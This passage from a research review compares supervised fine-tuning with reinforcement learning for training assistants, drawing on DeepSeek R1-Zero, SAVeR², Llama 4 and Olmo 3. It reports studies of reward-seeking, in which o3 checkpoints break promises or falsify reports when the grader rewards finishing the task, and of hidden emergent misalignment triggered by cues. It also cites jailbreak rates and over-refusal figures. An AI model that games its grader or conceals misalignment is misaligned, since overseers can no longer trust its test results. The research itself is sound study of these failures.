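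Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, take a more favourable view of SFT. Their method begins with a short round of SFT on answers to 100 harmful prompts, then uses GRPO with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning and offering useful advice. They ran GRPO with and without the SFT stage on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training reward was 0.75 with SFT and 0.42 without it after 20 steps, and 0.89 and 0.72 respectively after 100 steps.

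The comparison shows that a little SFT puts the model ahead early in training, but it includes no safety scores, so it doesn't show that the finished model is safer. Some of the lead may come from format, because the SFT examples show the model how to lay out a safety analysis, which the rewards partly measure. The run without SFT had closed about half the gap by step 100.

The effect of SFT also depended on model size. SFT alone raised the average safety score from 31 to 73 in the 1.5B model, but only from 44 to 50 in the 7B model. Adding GRPO raised the 7B model's score to 93. The comparison without SFT used the 1.5B model, which SFT helped most, so larger models might need SFT less. Sun and colleagues also started from DeepSeek's distilled models, so even the run labelled as having no SFT began from a model trained by imitation.

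The SAVeR² study tested jailbreaks, which Jia and colleagues did not. SAVeR² blocked 97% of attacks from three automated jailbreak methods, compared with 87% for a model trained with SFT on STAR-1. It also refused 22% of harmless prompts, many of which looked dangerous, compared with 35% for the STAR-1 model and 5% for the starting model. SAVeR² used different data and had SFT as well as reinforcement learning, so these results are better evidence about adding rewards than about removing demonstrations.

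The two papers' findings differ less than their recommendations. Both found that reward-based safety training did better than SFT alone, and Sun and colleagues add that some SFT can make reward-based training start faster. But both tested their models only when safety training ended. Showing that rewards produce firmer values would require training the models further on something else and testing them again.

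### Honesty that depends on the grader

Good scores after reinforcement learning may also not show why a model behaves well. When the behaviour developers want also earns reward, a model that is honest because its developers want honesty looks the same as one that is honest because honesty earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested cases where what developers wanted conflicted with what earned reward. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

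They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents with opposite messages. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task and its leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

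| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preference, whether that meant lying or telling the truth. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

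To check whether the late checkpoint simply responded more strongly to any document, the researchers set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another in pairs over harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training in every pair that included it, while pairs without the grader changed little. The trend was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others.

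In the open model gpt-oss-120b, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the choice of coding style by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in a version trained to cheat on coding tests.

These results make OpenAI's finding that chat scores improved during reinforcement learning harder to interpret. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test might have rated it trustworthy. Chat scores could similarly have improved partly because the models got better at recognising what a test rewards. OpenAI notes that its study didn't control for whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

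Højmark and colleagues didn't compare runs with and without initial SFT. The increase may also depend on the kind of reinforcement learning, since vigji found no comparable increase in Olmo 3. If varied training favours reward-seeking, as van der Weij and colleagues predict, SFT alone may not prevent it.

### Bad lessons that stay hidden

Imitation can also teach bad values that last. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. In the standard example, a chat model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user goes on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

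Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing good examples into the fine-tuning data often hides misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the models were instructed to format their answers as Python strings, the rate was 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for one trained on 90%.

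A cue unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave normal answers to a question about making money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

Later training on good examples didn't reliably remove the bad behaviour either. Models fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code training data. So a later stage of imitation can hide the effects of an earlier one without removing them, and a developer who tests only ordinary conversations could wrongly conclude that the bad values had gone.

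Dubiński and colleagues found some evidence that SFT on a model's own answers tends to leave less of this hidden misalignment than SFT on answers from elsewhere, but doesn't eliminate it. They used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, so it might have a similar advantage, but these experiments used only SFT. They also started from finished assistants, so they don't show how a model that had skipped SFT would respond.

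Good values from pretraining may not protect a model from narrow harmful training later. Tice and colleagues report that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs did not reduce emergent misalignment, although the documents' effect survived harmless further training.

### What the robustness tests leave out

None of these studies tests whether assistants trained without any SFT differ from those trained with it in their resistance to jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning or emergent misalignment. The nearest comparisons are the diagnosis task, where GRPO began without SFT on that task, and the safety-training experiments, where reinforcement learning began without safety SFT. All of these experiments started from models that could already act as assistants.

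Researchers could extend the two-assistant comparison proposed earlier by fine-tuning both assistants on the same insecure code, then questioning them with and without code-related cues. They could give separate copies more reinforcement learning on mathematics and test how they respond to rare, high-risk requests before and after. They could also give other copies documents that make opposite claims about the grader, to test whether either assistant's honesty depends on expected reward.

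It is hard to predict whether an assistant would hold up better with or without SFT. SFT might make the assistant persona strong enough to resist a small amount of bad training. But it might also lead the model to use one persona in every conversation, so bad behaviour learned from code could spread to all of them, as in the Alice and Bob experiment. A model without SFT might keep its personas more separate, which could confine the bad behaviour to code but also make it harder to find.

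## Released models that skipped or shortened supervised fine-tuning

DeepSeek released a large model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that skipped SFT and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It was excellent at mathematics but poor at following instructions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. DeepSeek restored SFT for DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for ordinary users.

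Other developers have shortened SFT or replaced part of it. Their reports describe full-sized models, but the developers usually changed several things at once and mostly rewarded mathematics and code.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they skipped SFT because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

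The training prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. Half the reward was for a correct result and half for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The reward did not cover tone, honesty or harmlessness. Over 10,400 steps, the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers.

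The KL penalty did little to keep the model close to the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer account, gives the penalty's weight, β, as 0.001. At that setting, the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by *e*¹⁰⁰⁰. The researchers also replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so after the first replacement the penalty no longer measured distance from the base model.

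Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare for most of the run and surged after step 8,000, which DeepSeek presents as the model learning to reflect on its work. But the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain part of the surge.

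Reinforcement learning didn't create the habit either. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero did so more often, though reflecting didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. This fits the mathematical models, in which reward amplifies the starting model's habits.

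R1-Zero's long answers may be partly a side effect of the loss in GRPO, its training algorithm, rather than of skipping SFT. Standard GRPO divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer has a weight of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so long wrong answers are discouraged less per token than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing longer and reasoning performance held up.

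### What R1-Zero did badly

DeepSeek had already made an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model, using SFT and then reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* compares them:

| Test | V3-Base | V3 (SFT first) | R1-Zero (no SFT) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | – | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
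| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | – | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | 49.6 | 12.2 |

R1-Zero scored 12 points below its base model on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows rules such as a limit on the number of sentences. Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to have made the model worse at following such rules, although differences in prompting could account for some of the drop. R1-Zero also tended to give only the final result after its reasoning, without explaining it to the reader.

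The decline doesn't always occur. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes training several base models with reinforcement learning and no SFT, using only 8,000 mathematics problems, and reports that the improvement carried over to tests of instruction following, general knowledge and science.

The comparison with V3 also can't isolate the effect of SFT, because the two models were trained with different rewards. R1-Zero's training never rewarded pleasant conversation or good writing. With such rewards, it might have scored far better on AlpacaEval, as the base models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained against a reward model did.

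R1-Zero's best-known oddity, mixing languages, seems to come mainly from a reward that ignored language. DeepSeek traces the mixing to V3-Base, whose pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. But SFT alone didn't prevent it, since a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT on R1's opening set of demonstrations also mixed languages more and more during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of reasoning that were in the intended language, which kept the language stable but slightly lowered coding scores.

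### The SFT stage that came back

DeepSeek used R1-Zero to help produce the demonstrations for its successor. It collected several thousand prompts, sampled R1-Zero's answers, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on this small set with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning.

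DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate answers for a much larger SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, and many of these came from V3's SFT data. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base, trained it on this dataset, and finished with reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests.

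| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 12.2 |
| SFT on several thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 25.6 |
| SFT of V3-Base on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| Final reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 53.3 |

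The IFEval scores come closest to showing what SFT preserves in a model of this size. R1 scored about 72 after a small amount of SFT followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, while similar reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model ended at 46.6. The runs weren't matched, since R1's also rewarded consistent language, but the gap is large and the SFT dataset was very small by DeepSeek's standards.

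Much of the improvement in chat came from the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness that DeepSeek introduced in the last stage. AlpacaEval scores rose by 25 points in that stage. R1-Zero had neither these rewards nor SFT, so its AlpacaEval score of 24.7 reflects the absence of both.

SFT may also have lowered R1's scores on some benchmarks. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8 vs. 71.5) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 vs. 78.8), and both differences were statistically significant. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions can limit a model because they often leave out the checking and reconsidering that help it reason.

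The most direct evidence about character comes from the models' use of pronouns. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person when solving problems, whereas R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek chose the first-person style because users find it more engaging, and says its motive was mainly commercial. It also warns that the style may make people trust the model too much, and that the model's lively reasoning mostly reflects its engineers' choices. A few thousand demonstrations were enough to teach the model this style, which a reader could easily mistake for something the model had developed by itself.

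*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found a similar difference in other models. After SFT on a small number of examples from a stronger reasoning model, a base model used many more human-sounding expressions and logical connectors than the same base model did after reinforcement learning. The SFT model also reasoned better.

### Why developers keep it

One practical reason DeepSeek gives for keeping SFT is that nobody has a reliable reward for tasks like creative writing. When the company trained against its helpfulness reward model for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps and relied on demonstrations for much of the rest. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes an outside researcher who similarly distinguishes mathematics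 from readers' subjective preferences.

SFT was also cheap. Creating the SFT data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero.

For smaller models, imitation worked better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47.0% on the AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% after SFT on R1's 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. This advantage depends on having R1 to imitate, and R1's abilities came partly from reinforcement learning.

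*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a common cycle for building reasoning models. Developers train a model with reinforcement learning, collect its answers, and fine-tune the original checkpoint on them, which gives the next round of reinforcement learning a better start. A first round that skips SFT can therefore serve to produce better data for later SFT.

### Safety results cover R1 but not R1-Zero

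DeepSeek's safety tables include V3 and R1 but leave out R1-Zero. On the company's own set of 1,120 questions, without its external safety filter, V3 gave unsafe answers 17.6% of the time and R1 25.2%. With jailbreak instructions added, the rates rose to 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.

Skipping SFT can't explain R1's weakness, because R1 and V3 both had SFT. R1 reused part of V3's SFT data, and its final stage included a safety reward based on 106,000 labelled examples. The extra training on reasoning is a more likely cause. R1-Zero had no safety training after pretraining, so it might well have done worse than R1, but these results can't show whether it would have.

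Some models trained only by imitation gave safe responses less often than R1. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and six smaller models that DeepSeek had made with SFT on R1's examples. On StrongReject, a set of 310 requests that break usage policies, R1 gave safe responses 84.7% of the time. The smaller models ranged from 19.2% to 55.3%, and the largest scored highest.

The largest of the models trained on R1's examples started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Jiang and colleagues selected pairs of responses from this model and the original Llama that a safety classifier had flagged, and had GPT-4o compare them. The original Llama won 45.7% of the comparisons and the R1-trained model won 32.3%. Evidently, SFT can weaken earlier safety training when most of the demonstrations are mathematics and code, much as Ren and colleagues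 found.

### Lighter SFT and other substitutes

Meta trained Llama 4 with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025). It kept SFT and DPO light because it had found that they could "over-constrain the model", which limited exploration during reinforcement learning and lowered accuracy in reasoning, code and mathematics. It used earlier Llama models to label SFT examples by difficulty and removed more than half of the data as too easy. For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95%.

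This agrees with the experiments in which long SFT, or SFT on easy solutions, left less for reinforcement learning to improve. But Meta gives no scores for the same model trained on the full dataset, so readers can't tell how much the cut helped. The newsletter Understanding AI called the launch a stumble, and Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came more than a year later. The reception is little evidence about SFT, though, because so much else in Llama 4 was new.

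Meta also reports that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean half as often. Lighter SFT could have contributed, since demonstrations can teach a model to refuse or take sides. Meta's deliberate work on political bias could have contributed too, and Meta doesn't separate the two effects.

Mistral tested the opposite change, adding demonstrations, in a side experiment in *Magistral* (2025). It fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million answers written by DeepSeek-R1, then ran reinforcement learning on its hardest problems. Reinforcement learning added more than 10 points on the 2025 AIME and 5 points on a coding test, bringing the model level with R1. The model still improved after heavy fine-tuning on a strong reasoner's answers, so the harm Meta describes probably depends on which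 examples a developer uses as well as how many.

An older approach kept an imitation stage but did without a written answer for every question. Before preference training, Anthropic's 2022 assistant went through context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. If *c* is a prompt showing how a good assistant behaves, π₀ the original model and π_θ the model in training, the loss on a user's request *x* is

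$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The original model's prompted answers serve as the training targets. If it answers politely 90% of the time with the prompt and 30% without it, training pushes the 30% towards 90%. Developers still choose a persona in advance, as in ordinary SFT, but the model's pretraining determines the details. DeepSeek also prompted R1-Zero to act as an assistant, but kept that prompt in place throughout training and rewarded only the results.

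SFT remains in use among leading developers. Google DeepMind's 2026 comparison, for instance, involved Gemini models that had SFT before reinforcement learning.

### Skipped, or moved into pretraining?

The strongest objection to all these cases is that the "base" models may have already learned to act as assistants by imitating questions and answers in their pretraining text. Skipping SFT would then change when the models imitated, and perhaps how much, but would not eliminate imitation.

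Liu and colleagues gave base models mathematics questions with no chat template or other instructions. The Qwen2.5 models they tried answered every time instead of continuing the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the models tested, so the researchers called it nearly a pure base model.

The prompt also affected the Qwen models' scores in a revealing way. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

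| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Worked examples normally help a base model, but these models scored lower with them than with the question alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the question alone the format closest to their training data. The pretraining data did include question-and-answer pairs from a chat model, but the joined format is a guess. Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5, so their success is weak evidence that a model doesn't need demonstrations.

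R1-Zero is a better case, though still an imperfect one. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3-Base's pretraining, but acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that the text included a large amount of worked reasoning. V3-Base could therefore have learned something of an existing assistant's manner from the web. Unlike Qwen, it needed a prompt to show that manner reliably.

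DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model needs a large model. But the company later got a different 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Qwen's own instruct version, and Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models had specialised in mathematics during pretraining, so the content of the pretraining data can do a lot to make up for a model's small size.

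Developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek disclosed its early setbacks, but a company that tries to skip SFT, gets a rambling model and goes back to using SFT may never mention it. Successful releases therefore make skipping SFT look more dependable than it is.

Developers can also teach values during pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did in their experiments. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any SFT, 9.9% of attacks on a jailbreak test succeeded against the ordinary base model, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% for two versions trained with the reflections. A developer could start reinforcement learning from such a model and truthfully report no SFT stage, even though imitation during pretraining had already taught it some safe behaviour.

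*Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of RL-Zero models, trained from the base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general chat, or a mixture of them. The researchers removed reinforcement-learning prompts that overlapped with the pretraining data, to guard against a model having already seen the problems. A model could still have learned from other questions and answers in the same style. Because the pretraining data is public, researchers can search it for such text and estimate how much informal SFT the model had.

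The chat version is the most useful of these for studying character, because its training extended beyond problems with a single correct answer. Researchers could put the value questions from *Value Drifts* to the chat version, the base model, and the Olmo 3 assistants that had SFT. The assistants' training differs in other ways too, so a difference between their answers and the chat version's wouldn't prove that SFT was the cause. But any answer that the chat version and the base model give and the assistants don't would be a good candidate for something SFT normally replaces.
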